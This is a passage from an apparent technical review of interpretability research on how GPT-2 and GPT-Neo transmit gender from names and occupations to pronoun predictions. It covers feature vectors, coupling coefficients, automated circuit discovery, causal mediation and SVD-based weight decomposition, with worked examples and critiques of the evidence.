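The result depends on the choice of $x_0$. Suppose that an MLP's effect on the pronoun is $\tanh(z)$, where $z$ is 3 for Mary and −3 for John. Going from John to Mary changes the output by almost 2, but the function is nearly flat at both ends, with a slope of about 0.01, so the gradient at either name greatly understates the effect of $z$. The slope halfway between them is 1, which reflects that effect much better. Dunefsky's forum post *Automatically finding feature vectors in the OV circuits of Transformers without using probing*, an early account of the method, therefore recommends taking one input on which the observable is positive and one on which it is negative,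 and finding the point on the line between them where it is zero.

Layer normalisation comes before every attention and MLP layer and before the unembedding. It subtracts the mean of a vector's numbers, divides by their standard deviation, and applies learned weights. Researchers can fold the learned weights into the next matrix, but the division is nonlinear, since it depends on the whole vector. Leaving out the constants, the function to differentiate is $n \cdot x / \lVert x \rVert$, and its gradient is

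$$\frac{1}{\lVert x \rVert}\left(n - \frac{n \cdot x}{\lVert x \rVert^2}\, x\right)$$

This is $n$ without its component along $x$, rescaled. Two random vectors with 2,048 numbers each are almost at right angles, with a cosine of around 0.02 in size, so removing that component barely turns $n$. The cosine between the old and new directions is about 0.9998. Dunefsky and Cohan's Theorem 1 makes this precise by bounding the average angle for random $n$ and $x$ in eight or more dimensions. Activations and gender directions aren't random, but even if $n$ and $x$ had a cosine of 0.3, the new direction would have a cosine of 0.95 with the original. The lowest cosine between the old and new directions that Dunefsky and Cohan measured was 0.998.

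So a researcher who wants only the direction can skip layer normalisation. The length of the feature vector is less reliable, because the gradient contains $1/\lVert x \rVert$ and the length of activations varies. Baroni, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025), in *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time*, found that the activation vector at the first token of a text is often close to ten times as long as the others in GPT-2 models. They also estimated the direct effect of each head in GPT-2 small on the logit of the correct next token, with the normalisation scale held constant. Compared with the exact effects, these estimates were off by 49% of the average effect. They looked at single logits on general text, so the error for a pronoun difference may be larger or smaller, but it would be unwise to treat the length of a feature vector as more than a rough guide.

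### The coupling coefficient

Once there are feature vectors for two observables, a researcher may want to know whether an input that scores high on one will score high on the other. The cosine between the vectors gives only part of the answer, because it ignores their lengths. Dunefsky and Cohan use the coupling coefficient:

$$C(y_1, y_2) = \frac{y_1 \cdot y_2}{\lVert y_1 \rVert^2}$$

To see where it comes from, take an input $x$ whose score on the first vector is $x \cdot y_1 = k$. Any such input is the sum of a fixed part along $y_1$ and a remainder $w$ at right angles to it:

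$$x = \frac{k}{\lVert y_1 \rVert^2}\, y_1 + w$$

Taking the dot product with $y_2$ gives

$$x \cdot y_2 = k\, C(y_1, y_2) + w \cdot y_2$$

If $w$ is equally likely to point in any direction perpendicular to $y_1$, the last term averages to zero, and the expected score on $y_2$ is $k$ times the coupling coefficient. Dunefsky and Cohan prove this for inputs spread evenly over a sphere, restricted to those with the given score on $y_1$.

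If $y_1 = (2, 0)$ and $y_2 = (1.5, 0.5)$, their dot product is 3 and $\lVert y_1 \rVert^2$ is 4, so $C = 0.75$. The cosine is about 0.95. An input that scores 4 on $y_1$ has the form $(2, t)$, so its score on $y_2$ is $3 + 0.5t$. Positive and negative values of $t$ are equally likely, so the expected score is 3, which is 0.75 times 4. If the input has length 2.5, then $t$ is 1.5 or −1.5, and the actual score is 3.75 or 2.25. This range narrows as the angle between the two vectors shrinks.

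The coefficient isn't symmetric. In the example, $C(y_1, y_2)$ is 0.75 and $C(y_2, y_1)$ is 1.2, which isn't the reciprocal of 0.75. The product of the two coefficients is 0.9, the square of the cosine. For inputs with no preferred direction, $C$ is the slope of the regression line that predicts one score from the other, and the squared cosine is $r^2$, the share of variance that the line explains.

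### Subject and object pronouns in GPT-Neo

Dunefsky and Cohan used these tools to test whether GPT-Neo-1.3B reads the same feature from a name when it predicts " she" or " he" as when it predicts " her" or " him". Mathwin and colleagues had earlier examined only subject pronouns, in GPT-2 small.

Dunefsky's forum post gives the set-up and most of the measurements. The subject prompts have the form "So, [NAME] really is a great friend, isn't", and the object prompts have the form "What do I think about [NAME]? Well, to be honest, I love". [NAME] is one of ten women's names or ten men's names, each one token long. Dunefsky first computed every head's feature vector for each observable and ranked the heads by vector length. All else being equal, a head's contribution is proportional to this length, so heads with long vectors are worth checking. Dunefsky then used activation patching to measure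 how much each head mattered on the actual prompts. The table lists the four heads with the longest vectors. The first number in a head's name is its layer, and the second is its place in that layer.

| Head | Vector length, subject | Vector length, object | Patching effect, subject | Patching effect, object |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 18::11 | 237 | 157 | under 0.64 | under 0.52 |
| 17::14 | 236 | 159 | 4.79 | 3.56 |
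| 13::11 | 186 | 145 | 4.55 | 2.13 |
| 15::13 | 145 | 112 | 1.08 | 3.07 |

These four heads include the three with the largest patching effects out of all 384, which is a very good result for a calculation that uses only weights. The fourth, 18::11, has the longest subject vector but isn't among the top four heads by patching. Dunefsky suspects that it doesn't attend to the tokens that carry gender. If so, it would resemble the dormant pathway of the previous section, because its weights would turn gender into a pronoun if the head received that information. Its subject vector could still be long, since a feature vector describes what a head would do with any input, including inputs it never gets.

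The subject and object vectors of these heads were nearly parallel. For three of the heads, Dunefsky also scored the prompts' activations on both vectors and fitted a line to predict the object score from the subject score.

| Head | Cosine | Coupling coefficient | Fitted slope | $r^2$ of the fit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 17::14 | 0.988 | 0.671 | 0.678 | 0.998 |
| 15::13 | 0.982 | 0.773 | 0.794 | 0.981 |
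| 13::11 | 0.935 | 0.736 | 0.756 | 0.927 |

The coefficients computed from the weights predict the slopes to within 3%. That test used only twenty names in two sentence frames, so the agreement could have been a peculiarity of the prompts. Dunefsky and Cohan repeated the comparison on about a million tokens, and the coefficients were again close to the fitted slopes.

Dunefsky and Cohan also compared observable propagation with two standard ways of finding a direction from data, regression and difference in means. Given 60 prompts, these methods did worse, and they conclude that observable propagation is better when data are scarce. This is a modest advantage for pronouns, because prompts are easy to write. It matters more when examples are hard to write or label, and the paper also covers tasks such as predicting political parties and detecting programming languages.

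### Is it really the same feature?

Subject and object pronouns are related words, so their vectors might be similar before any head is involved, which would weaken the cosine of 0.98 as evidence of a shared feature. Dunefsky's post includes a control for this. The " she" minus " he" vector and the " her" minus " him" vector have a cosine of only 0.57 at the unembedding, so the heads make them much more similar.

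A less interesting explanation is still possible, which is that a head's OV matrix may amplify a few directions far more than the rest and so make almost any two observables look alike. Suppose a head multiplies the first number by 10 and leaves the second unchanged. The vectors (1, 1) and (1, −1) are at right angles, but the step backwards through the head turns them into (10, 1) and (10, −1), whose cosine is 0.98, as high as the figures in the table.

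The right control is an unrelated pair of observables in the same head. The post supplies one for 15::13, where two observables about occupations have a cosine of 0.49, so this head at least doesn't map every pair to nearly the same direction. The same check on 17::14 and 13::11 would need only their weights. Even if a head can pass on only one strong feature from a name, the two predictions do share that feature if it raises both " she" and " her". But the overlap might come from the head's limited capacity, so it doesn't show that the model has a special concept of gender that it applies to both cases.

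The evidence for sharing is weaker outside the attention heads. In preliminary experiments, Dunefsky found that the subject and object vectors of MLP layers had a cosine similarity of around 0.60, hardly above the 0.57 at the unembedding. Perhaps the MLPs treat the two kinds of pronoun differently. But Dunefsky acknowledges that each vector is a gradient at one chosen point, and that a different choice might have given a higher similarity.

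### Real activations are not spread over a sphere

The derivation of the coupling coefficient assumes that the part of the input at right angles to $y_1$ has no preferred direction. Activations in a trained model can easily break this assumption. In the two-number example, suppose the second number always equals the first. An input that scores 4 on $y_1$ is then (2, 2), and it scores 4 on $y_2$ rather than the 3 that the coefficient predicts. If the second number is always the negative of the first, the input is (2, −2) and scores 2 on $y_2$. The true slope is 1 in the first case and 0.5 in the second, but the coefficient is 0.75 in both.

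The table can be used to test the assumption. If the activations had no preferred direction, $r^2$ would equal the squared cosine, which is 0.977 for head 17::14, 0.964 for 15::13 and 0.875 for 13::11. The measured values are higher, at 0.998, 0.981 and 0.927. So the activations on these prompts do have preferred directions, probably because the prompts differ mainly in the name, and the names differ along directions to which both vectors respond. The slopes were still close to the prediction. This is reassuring about these heads, but the theorem alone doesn't explain why the coefficient works so well, and it might not work as well for another pair of observables.

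### Attention that changes with the name

The larger assumption is that attention weights stay fixed. Replacing Mary with John changes the vector at the name, and it may also change how much a head attends there. *A mechanistic study of language model introspection* (2026) uses an exact formula to separate these two effects. For a single position and one feature vector $y$, with $x$ and $a$ the old activation and attention weight and $x'$ and $a'$ the new ones, the formula becomes

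$$a'\,(y \cdot x') - a\,(y \cdot x) = a'\, y \cdot (x' - x) + (a' - a)\, y \cdot x$$

The first term on the right comes from the change in content and the second from the change in attention. Suppose Mary scores 4 on $y$ and John scores −4, and the head gives Mary an attention weight of 0.5. If attention stays fixed, replacing Mary with John changes the head's contribution from 2 to −2, a drop of 4. If the head instead gives John a weight of 0.25, the contribution falls to −1, a drop of 3, of which 2 comes from content and 1 from attention. Observable propagation cannot predict the part that comes from attention.

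According to *Why Linear Interpretability Works* (2026), attention affects only how much of a feature a head moves, so ignoring the QK part gives the right direction but possibly the wrong size. This is roughly what happened with head 18::11.

The patching results also fit this, and they show how large the errors in size can be. Head 15::13 has a coupling coefficient of about 0.77, so it should matter about 0.77 times as much for object pronouns as for subject pronouns, but in patching it matters 2.8 times as much. The coefficient for 13::11 is 0.74, and the ratio of its patching effects is 0.47. Only 17::14 is reasonably close, at 0.67 against 0.74. Two predictions can therefore use the same direction in a head but depend on that head to very different degrees. Dunefsky calls the coefficients a decent estimate of these ratios across heads and attributes the errors to attention. The sentence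 frames probably contribute too, because a head may attend to the name strongly after "isn't" and weakly after "love". Patching also counts effects that pass through later components, whereas these feature vectors cover only the direct route.

Dunefsky tested the vectors more directly by adding 50 times a head's feature vector to the activation at an important token, or subtracting it. All twelve interventions, on three heads and both observables, moved the logit difference in the expected direction. In a linear model, adding and subtracting would have equal and opposite effects, but here they often didn't. For subject pronouns, adding the vector of head 13::11 raised the difference by 12.7, while subtracting it lowered the difference by only 4.1. For head 17::14 the shifts were around 90 to 100, far larger than any real name would produce. These results support the idea that the vectors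 have the right signs, but they are a poor test of whether the linear approximation holds for normal text.

The method also can't find a gender direction that a head might use to decide where to attend, because that direction would be in the QK part, and observables don't propagate back to it. This could matter whenever a text mentions more than one person. Dunefsky lists this omission as the biggest limitation and gives induction heads as an example of what observable propagation can't model.

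### Later work on the same idea

Approximating MLPs as linear has turned out to be a serious limitation for related methods. Attribution patching uses a gradient to estimate the result of activation patching, much as observable propagation uses one to approximate an MLP. Researchers had blamed layer normalisation for some of attribution patching's errors. Baroni and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-2 small until it worked without layer normalisation, and found that attribution patching was no more accurate on prompts from Wang and colleagues' name task. They conclude that the errors probably come from other nonlinearities, of which the main ones are attention and the MLPs.

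Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda (2024), in *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits*, changed how the method deals with MLPs, because an MLP's gradient describes its behaviour only for a given input. If patching shows that a feature for Polish surnames activates some later feature on one text, features for other surnames might activate it on other texts, and the gradient on the first text wouldn't show this. So they trained a substitute for each MLP layer, called a transcoder, a much wider network in which only a few units are active at a time. Each unit has an encoder vector, which determines when it is active, and a decoder vector, which it adds to the output. The direct contribution of one unit to a unit in a later layer is the earlier unit's activation, which depends on the text, times the dot product of its decoder vector with the later unit's encoder vector, which is the same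 for every text.

They trace paths backwards with a search that they say is largely based on Dunefsky and Cohan's. At each step, the search keeps the strongest contributions and repeats from those. They treat attention heads as before, except that a later unit's encoder vector replaces $W_U^\top n$.

To test whether such an analysis could predict behaviour, they picked units in GPT-2 small and tried to infer what each responded to without reading any of the text that activated it. For one unit in layer 8, the paths led back to semicolons, years, opening brackets and surnames. They guessed that the unit responded to semicolons in citations that list several works in one pair of brackets, and the text showed that they were right. This test is stricter than the pronoun experiment, in which Dunefsky and Cohan knew which names and pronouns to expect. The method also has limits, because a transcoder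 only approximates the MLP it replaces, and the search still treats attention patterns as fixed.

The measurements of subject and object pronouns all come from GPT-Neo-1.3B, an open model from 2021, and newer models may not depend so heavily on three heads. Repeating the weight calculation on another model would take little compute. *Beyond Components* (2025) also finds gender-related directions in OV matrices, but it decomposes the matrices themselves instead of starting from an observable.

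## Attention heads and circuits that carry gender to the pronoun

A circuit is a subset of a model's components and connections that reproduces the model's behaviour on a task. Researchers look for circuits to find which components together are enough to predict " she" from "Mary". A feature vector describes only what one head, or one chain of heads, passes on, so it doesn't identify that set.

*Have Faith in Faithfulness* (Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov, 2024) treats the model as a graph whose nodes are attention heads and MLP layers. Each node has an edge to every later node because they all share the residual stream. GPT-2 small has 32,491 edges, even though it has only 144 heads and 12 MLP layers.

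### Faithfulness and minimality

To test a circuit, a researcher runs the model on "Mary went home because" but makes every edge outside the circuit carry the value it had in the John run. If the circuit contains everything that matters, the model should still predict " she". Faithfulness puts the result on a scale:

$$\text{faithfulness} = \frac{m - b'}{b - b'}$$

Here $b$ and $b'$ are the full model's logit differences on the Mary and John prompts, and $m$ is the logit difference with only the circuit intact. If $b$ is 3, $b'$ is −3 and $m$ is 2.1, the circuit recovers 5.1 of the 6 points between $b'$ and $b$, or 85%. Hanna and colleagues aim for at least 85% with 1–2% of the edges.

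The full model is 100% faithful to itself, so a faithfulness score is informative only for a small circuit. A circuit is minimal if removing any more of it would make it less faithful. Researchers rarely prove that a circuit is minimal, and usually stop removing parts at some threshold instead.

Faithfulness can also exceed 100%, because some model components make the right answer less likely, and a circuit without them can outperform the full model. So a high score doesn't guarantee that the circuit is complete, meaning that it includes all the important components, even the unhelpful ones. Hanna and colleagues say they would like to prove completeness but that it is hard to test.

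### Direct and indirect effects in GPT-2

Much of this work follows *Causal Mediation Analysis for Interpreting Neural NLP* (Vig, Gehrmann and colleagues, 2020). Medical researchers can use causal mediation analysis to separate a drug's direct effect from the effect of the aspirin that patients take for its side effects. In a language model, researchers change a word in the input and measure how much of the effect on the output passes through a particular attention head or neuron.

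After "The nurse said that", GPT-2 gave " she" a probability of 22.4% and " he" 3.1%, so the ratio of " he" to " she" was 0.14. After "The man said that", the ratio was 13.1. Vig and colleagues define the total effect as the proportional change in this ratio, here about 93. They then split it for each component:

- The indirect effect is the change when the prompt still has "nurse" but the component takes the value it has for "man".
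- The direct effect is the change when the prompt has "man" but the component keeps its value for "nurse".

Activation patching measures both the indirect effect, which is how much of the change one component can produce by itself, and the direct effect, which is how much happens without it.

The neuron experiments used 17 sentence templates and 169 occupations. Here a "neuron" is one of the numbers in a layer's vector at the occupation word, not an MLP neuron as described earlier. In GPT-2 small, changing 4% of these neurons had as much effect as changing all of them, and more than half of that 4% were in the embedding or the first layer.

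The 4% figure is less surprising given the experiment's design. The two prompts differ only in the occupation word, so swapping that word's embedding must reproduce the entire effect. The embedding makes up 768 of the roughly 10,000 neurons tested, so the design guaranteed that a set of about 8% of them would be enough. In the experiment, half as many were enough.

Vig and colleagues also report that neurons work synergistically. In GPT-2 small, the indirect effects of single neurons add up to 4.0, but changing all neurons at once has an effect of 112.3. Some of this gap comes from the measure, because a ratio of probabilities is exponential in the logit difference. If two neurons that don't interact each add 1 to the logit difference, each has an effect of $e - 1$, about 1.7, on its own. Together they have an effect of $e^2 - 1$, about 6.4, which is nearly twice the sum.

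In the best-known result on attention heads, intervening on 10 of GPT-2 small's 144 heads was enough to match the effect of intervening on all of them. The first six heads the search picked were in layers 4 and 5. The experiment tested how the model interprets a pronoun already in the prompt, not which pronoun it predicts. The prompts came from WinoBias, a test of whether a system links pronouns to the stereotyped occupation. In one prompt, "The nurse examined the farmer for injuries because she", Vig and colleagues changed "she" to "he" and measured whether the model gave a higher probability to "was caring", which fits the nurse, or "was screaming", which fits the farmer. The 10 heads help work out whom a pronoun refers to, but they may not be the heads that determine whether the model predicts " she" or " he".

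A gender-neutral version of the experiment replaced the occupation with "person" and measured the probability of " they". The effect was spread much more evenly over the layers of GPT-2 medium. The paper takes this as a sign that the model had not learned a distinct representation of gender-neutral reference, though the experiment couldn't rule out that the model was predicting a plural "they".

### Pruning edges automatically

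Patching all 32,491 edges by hand is impractical, and testing every combination is impossible. Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability*, automated the search with an algorithm called ACDC:

1. Start with the whole graph and a threshold $\tau$.
2. Begin at the output and take the edges that enter it one at a time. Replace the edge's value with its value from the corrupted run.
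3. Measure how much further the output has moved from the full model's. The usual measure is the KL divergence, which compares the probabilities of all possible next tokens.
4. If the increase is less than $\tau$, remove the edge for good. Otherwise keep it.
5. Move back to earlier components and repeat until none are left.

On a task about comparing years, ACDC kept 68 edges of GPT-2 small, all of which researchers had already found by hand. ACDC's result depends on $\tau$, on the corrupted prompts and sometimes on the order in which the algorithm tries the edges. Conmy and colleagues show one reason the order can matter, using a toy model in which either of two heads can produce the output alone. ACDC removes whichever head it tries first, because the other still produces the output, and then has to keep the other. Wang and colleagues found such backups in a real model when they knocked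 out the heads that copied names.

ACDC is also slow, since each edge needs its own run of the model. Edge attribution patching (EAP) estimates the effect of every edge from two forward passes and one backward pass. It multiplies the change in an edge's value by the gradient of the output at the receiving end, which the backward pass computes. The estimates can be rough. *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery* (2023) compared them with real patching and found an $R^2$ of 0.27.

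One source of error is a gradient that is nearly flat at the clean prompt, as in the earlier $\tanh$ example. Hanna and colleagues deal with this by averaging gradients taken at several points between the two prompts, a technique called integrated gradients. In their method, EAP-IG, the score of the edge from component $u$ to component $v$ is

$$(z'_u - z_u)^\top \; \frac{1}{m} \sum_{k=1}^{m} \frac{\partial L\!\left(e' + \tfrac{k}{m}(e - e')\right)}{\partial h_v}$$

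- $z_u$ is the output of $u$ on the clean prompt and $z'_u$ is its output on the corrupted one, so the first bracket is the change that a patch would make.
- $e$ and $e'$ are the token embeddings of the clean and corrupted prompts. The expression $e' + \frac{k}{m}(e - e')$ is a blend of the two, for example three-fifths Mary and two-fifths John. No text has these embeddings, but the model can still process them.
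- $L$ is the loss, usually the logit difference with its sign reversed.
- $h_v$ is the input to $v$, so the derivative gives the sensitivity of the loss to that input.
- $m$ is the number of blends. Hanna and colleagues use 5.

The product estimates how much the loss would rise if the researcher patched the edge. In the $\tanh$ example, $z$ is 3 for Mary and −3 for John, and the true drop in the output is 1.99. EAP uses only the slope at Mary, which gives an estimate of 0.06. If $z$ moves evenly between the two values as the embeddings blend, EAP-IG averages the slopes at −1.8, −0.6, 0.6, 1.8 and 3. The average is 0.328, and multiplying it by the change in $z$, which is 6, gives an estimate of 1.97.

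EAP-IG's improvement over EAP matters less for gender than for some other tasks. Hanna and colleagues tested both methods on six tasks in GPT-2 small. The gender task used 986 prompts like "The nurse said that", and the corrupted prompts had "man" or "woman" as the subject. Both methods found circuits with faithfulness above 80% on this task, but up to about 500 edges, circuits built from real patching scores were more faithful than those from either method. EAP-IG was clearly better than EAP on subject-verb agreement, where EAP's circuits were completely unfaithful until they had 1,000 edges.

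### A pronoun circuit in GPT-2 small

Mathwin and Corlouer (2023), in *Identifying a Preliminary Circuit for Predicting Gendered Pronouns in GPT-2 Small*, applied ACDC to pronoun prediction during a hackathon. Their prompts were tag questions such as "So Dave is a really great friend, isn't", which GPT-2 should continue with " he". The corrupted prompts replaced the name with "That person". English grammar requires the pronoun in the tag to agree with the subject, which is why Veloso and Schütze later wrote 30 prompts of this type.

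Conmy and colleagues describe the circuit that ACDC found with 100 such prompts. In this circuit, information moves from the name to the pronoun in three steps. Layers and heads are numbered from zero.

| Position | Main components | What happens there |
|---|---|---|
| The name | Head 0::4, MLPs 0, 3 and 5 | The model processes the name |
| " is" | Heads 4::3 and 6::0, MLP 7 | The heads attend to the name and bring information to " is" |
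| "'t", the last token | Heads 9::7 and 10::9, MLPs 10 and 11 | The heads attend to " is", and the expected pronoun becomes more likely |

Surprisingly, the last heads get the gender information from " is", a verb that has nothing to do with gender, although they could attend to the name directly. MLP 7 at " is" has more incoming edges than any other node in the circuit. Mathwin and Corlouer also found that the heads attend to the positions the circuit predicts in normal runs of the model, and that path patching supports the importance of the route through " is".

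The circuit recovers about 65% of the model's performance with 5% of the possible pairs of heads and positions. A judge at the hackathon thought the 5% figure overstated how selective the circuit is, because most words in the sentence probably don't matter for the task and any circuit would leave them out. At other thresholds, Mathwin and Corlouer also found a smaller circuit and one that performed better than the full model.

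They describe the circuit as preliminary and leave the algorithm it implements to further work. They identify which components matter, but not what MLPs 3 and 5 compute from "Dave" or exactly what the heads write at " is". The circuit also leaves a third of the behaviour unaccounted for.

Using "That person" makes the map harder to interpret, because the corrupted prompts lack a name as well as a gender. The same judge would have used a name of the other gender. The judge was also surprised that information from the name affects how strongly the last token attends to " is", and the choice of corrupted prompt might be relevant here. Perhaps the early heads mark " is" as a place where the model has stored something about a person, whatever that person's gender. That mark would be the same for Mary and John, so a circuit found by contrasting the two names would not include it.

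### Three searches for the same heads

If a circuit reflects how the model works, different search methods should find roughly the same one. *Identifying and Adapting Transformer-Components Responsible for Gender Bias* (Chintam, Beloch and colleagues, 2023) tested this on GPT-2 small, using 5,083 prompts such as "The nurse said that" and versions with "man" or "woman" replacing the occupation. The study looked only at effects on the last position, and mainly at attention heads, which have to carry gender to that position from the occupation word.

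They compared three methods for selecting heads. Causal mediation ranks heads by their individual indirect effects, and they kept the top 10. ACDC finds a full circuit, and they took the heads in it. Their own method, DiffMask+, uses gradient descent to learn a mask, which assigns each of the 144 heads a number between 0 and 1. A head with a value of 1 gets its output from the replacement prompt. Training rewards a mask that flips the pronoun with few heads and without changing the model's other predictions much.

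Each method selected 10 heads, and 5 of these were common to all three. That is far more than chance, since three random sets of 10 would share fewer than 0.1 heads on average. But the agreement was far from complete, even though all three methods used the same prompts and the same kind of swap.

The heads that Chintam and colleagues found in GPT-2 small were mostly in the last layers, whereas Vig and colleagues found theirs in the middle layers. Chintam and colleagues attribute the difference to the datasets. That seems right, since Vig and colleagues' prompts tested what follows a pronoun rather than which pronoun comes next. Which heads count as "gender bias heads" in GPT-2 small therefore depends on the task, even when researchers describe the tasks with the same words.

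Chintam and colleagues then fine-tuned the chosen heads on sentences with equal numbers of masculine and feminine pronouns, and left the rest of the model unchanged. The table shows how often the model preferred the stereotypical option on three tests, where 50% would mean no overall preference. CrowS-Pairs covers gender stereotypes in general, and Professions consists of the prompts used for the search. Perplexity measures how badly the model predicts ordinary text, so lower is better.

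| What they fine-tuned | CrowS-Pairs | WinoBias | Professions | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 58% | 63% | 84% | 23.7 |
| Whole model | 59% | 60% | 82% | 34.2 |
| 10 random heads | 58% | 61% | 83% | 27.7 |
| Last 4 attention layers | 58% | 60% | 81% | 26.7 |
| Causal mediation heads | 56% | 62% | 82% | 27.6 |
| DiffMask+ heads | 55% | 62% | 81% | 27.8 |

Fine-tuning the chosen heads gave the best result on CrowS-Pairs, but the improvement was only two or three points. On WinoBias, it did slightly worse than fine-tuning random heads. It harmed the model's general ability much less than fine-tuning everything, but so did fine-tuning random heads, so the benefit came from changing few parameters rather than from choosing the right ones. The model's accuracy at matching words like "herself" to their subjects stayed at about 95%, so reducing stereotypes didn't impair its handling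 of factual gender. However, the reductions were too small to test this well.

The paper reports identical results for the ACDC heads and the causal mediation heads on every measure. This may be a mistake in the tables, because the reported overlaps imply that the two sets of heads differ.

### "The nurse" against "the man"

Vig et al., Hanna et al. and Chintam et al. all compare an occupation with "man" or "woman". *Beyond Patching* (2026) uses the same contrast and describes it as isolating the occupation's contribution to the pronoun, though the contrast doesn't quite do that.

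Suppose a head responds only to factual gender, adding nothing to the logit difference after "nurse" and lowering it by 2 after "man". Patching its value from the "man" run into the "nurse" run makes " he" more likely, so the head scores highly on a gender bias task even though it doesn't contribute to the stereotype.

Comparing two occupations, such as "nurse" and "mechanic", would avoid this problem because neither word states a gender. The head in the example would add nothing in either run, so patching it would have no effect. The usual contrast is popular because it changes the pronoun strongly and reliably. But a circuit found with it may mix the two kinds of gender, so it can't show whether the model handles them separately. Veloso and Schütze address that question by comparing circuits for different gender cues.

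### Are circuits stable?

Bashir, Chandna and Sen (2025) report that circuits for bias change when researchers reword the prompts or fine-tune the model. Chen and colleagues (2026) argue that a single task can have several distinct circuits. If both are right, a list of heads found with one set of prompts may depend as much on the prompts and the search method as on the model.

*How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (Li and Subramani, 2026) gives the most detailed measurements, from five models on six tasks, none of them about gender. The overlap of two circuits is the number of components in both divided by the number in either. Changing the method changed the circuits more than changing the task did. Circuits for the same task from EAP-IG and from another gradient-based method had an overlap of only 0.23, while EAP-IG circuits for two different tasks had an overlap of 0.56.

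Li and Subramani also switched off circuits of attention heads and MLP layers found with EAP-IG. Switching off a task's own circuit reduced accuracy by only 0.7 percentage points more than switching off another task's. The circuits consisted largely of the same MLP layers, which seem necessary for almost everything the models do. Circuits of individual MLP neurons were much more specific to their task, but they varied from prompt to prompt. Typically, only about 4% of the neurons in one prompt's circuit also appeared in the circuits of at least half the prompts.

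This is a serious problem for any claim that a set of components is "the gender circuit". If switching off such a circuit makes the model get pronouns wrong, researchers should also switch off a circuit for an unrelated task, such as arithmetic, and check that the model still gets pronouns right. The random heads used by Chintam and colleagues are a weaker control, because they may have very little effect on any task.

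However, overlap can mislead in both directions. Hanna and colleagues found two circuits with a node overlap of 0.58. One recovered 61% of the behaviour on the other's task, but the other recovered 20% in return. They recommend running each circuit on the other task instead of counting shared parts. When they did this, most pairs of unrelated tasks had faithfulness near zero, although a large circuit for naming categories, such as gems for diamonds, worked moderately well on the gender task. So circuits defined by their edges may be more specific than Li and Subramani's lists of components suggest.

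Different circuits for the same behaviour can each be valid. If two heads back each other up, a circuit with either one can be faithful, and both circuits describe something the model can do. Researchers can check for backups by noising the whole circuit while the rest of the model runs normally. If the model still predicts " she", it has another route to that prediction outside the circuit.

Faithfulness scores usually come from average-case tests. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (2026) uses a harsher test, in which an adversary chooses how to disturb the parts left out of a pruned graph for predicting " her". The prediction gets worse under this test.

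A circuit can still support the narrower claim that, in a particular model, on particular prompts and with a particular contrast, its connections are enough to produce a stated share of the pronoun preference. Claims about a route can be stronger than claims about a list of heads, because researchers can test them in several ways. Pruning, attention patterns and path patching all support Mathwin and Corlouer's route through " is". Measuring the same circuit's faithfulness on prompts like "Mary went home because", which don't contain "is", would test whether the route extends beyond tag questions.

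## Gender directions inside heads and weight matrices

The circuits in the previous section consist of whole heads and MLP layers, but a head may be too coarse a unit for locating gender. Each head in GPT-2 small compresses its input from 768 numbers to 64 before copying anything. It can therefore carry up to 64 separate quantities, and gender may be only one of them. Patching the head replaces all of them at once, so it doesn't show which one changed the pronoun.

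A single head can also be too small a unit of analysis, because several heads may perform one function together. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* describes a pair of weight patterns in a small model that makes several heads in the same layer attend to recent tokens. When the researchers removed the pair's contribution, all of those heads lost this behaviour. Two recent methods split the weights into smaller parts, one by dividing each head and the other by finding parts that can span several heads.

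### Splitting a matrix into singular directions

Singular value decomposition (SVD) rewrites any matrix as a sum of simple pieces. Each piece reads its input along one direction, multiplies the result by a fixed strength and writes it along another direction:

$$\text{output} = \sum_k \sigma_k\,(x \cdot u_k)\, v_k$$

Piece $k$ reads along $u_k$ and writes along $v_k$, and its strength is the singular value $\sigma_k$. The reading directions are at right angles to each other, and so are the writing directions.

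For example, SVD splits the two-number OV matrix from earlier into two pieces. One reads (0, 1), writes (1, 0) and has strength 3. The other reads (1, 0), writes (0, 1) and has strength 1. The logit difference depended only on the first number at " because", so only the stronger piece, which writes to that number, carries gender to the pronoun.

In *Beyond Components*, Ahmad, Joshi and Modi apply SVD to the QK and OV matrices of every head in GPT-2 small, and to both matrices of every MLP layer. These layers also add biases, which are constants that don't depend on the input. To include these in the SVD, the researchers put a 1 in front of each input vector and add the bias to the matrix as an extra row, forming what they call an augmented matrix.

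They then learn which pieces the pronoun task needs. Each piece gets a mask $m_k$ between 0 and 1. In the OV and MLP matrices, the masked output is

$$\sum_k \sigma_k\,\big[(m_k x + (1 - m_k)\,x') \cdot u_k\big]\, v_k$$

Here $x'$ is the activation from a corrupted prompt, which calls for the other pronoun. A piece with a mask of 1 works normally, and a piece with a mask of 0 behaves as if it had read the corrupted prompt. In the QK matrices, the mask only shrinks a piece, because mixing two prompts in the same attention scores could create spurious matches between tokens. The model's weights stay frozen while gradient descent adjusts the masks to minimise

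$$\mathrm{KL}(p \,\Vert\, p_M) + \lambda \sum_k m_k$$

The first term penalises any difference between the full model's predictions, $p$, and the masked model's, $p_M$. The second pushes masks towards zero, and $\lambda$ controls the strength of that push.

The prompts were tag questions like those Mathwin and Corlouer used, with 1,000 for training and 307 for testing. The masks pruned 96.8% of the pieces, and the KL divergence from the full model was 0.13. Accuracy fell only from 0.77 to 0.75. Exact match, presumably the share of prompts on which the pruned and full models gave the same top token, was 0.86.

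The remaining 3.2% is still about 1,200 of the model's roughly 37,000 pieces. Each head has 64 QK pieces and 65 OV pieces, and each MLP layer adds about 1,500. The pruned OV and MLP pieces also still process whatever the two prompts have in common, as edges outside a circuit do. The result therefore supports a claim about which pieces carry the difference between David and Mary, but it doesn't show that GPT-2 could complete these sentences with only 3% of its pieces.

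### The "he" and "she" pieces

An OV piece always writes along the same direction. Multiplying this direction by the unembedding matrix shows which tokens' logits the piece raises. The prompt determines only the size and sign of the piece's activation, and a negative activation lowers the same logits. The table lists some of the pieces that raise pronouns, numbered from zero in order of strength within each head.

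| Head and piece | Tokens it raises most | Strength | Activation, masculine prompts | Activation, feminine prompts | Mask |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9::7, piece 1 | his, he, himself | 8.87 | 0.115 | −0.453 | 1.00 |
| 11::8, piece 6 | his, him, he | 6.52 | 0.134 | −0.412 | 1.00 |
| 10::9, piece 0 | her, she, herself | 9.15 | −0.273 | 0.652 | 1.00 |
| 10::9, piece 1 | her, she, herself | 7.87 | −0.241 | 0.512 | 0.82 |
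| 9::7, piece 0 | their, they | 9.23 | −0.334 | −0.174 | 1.00 |
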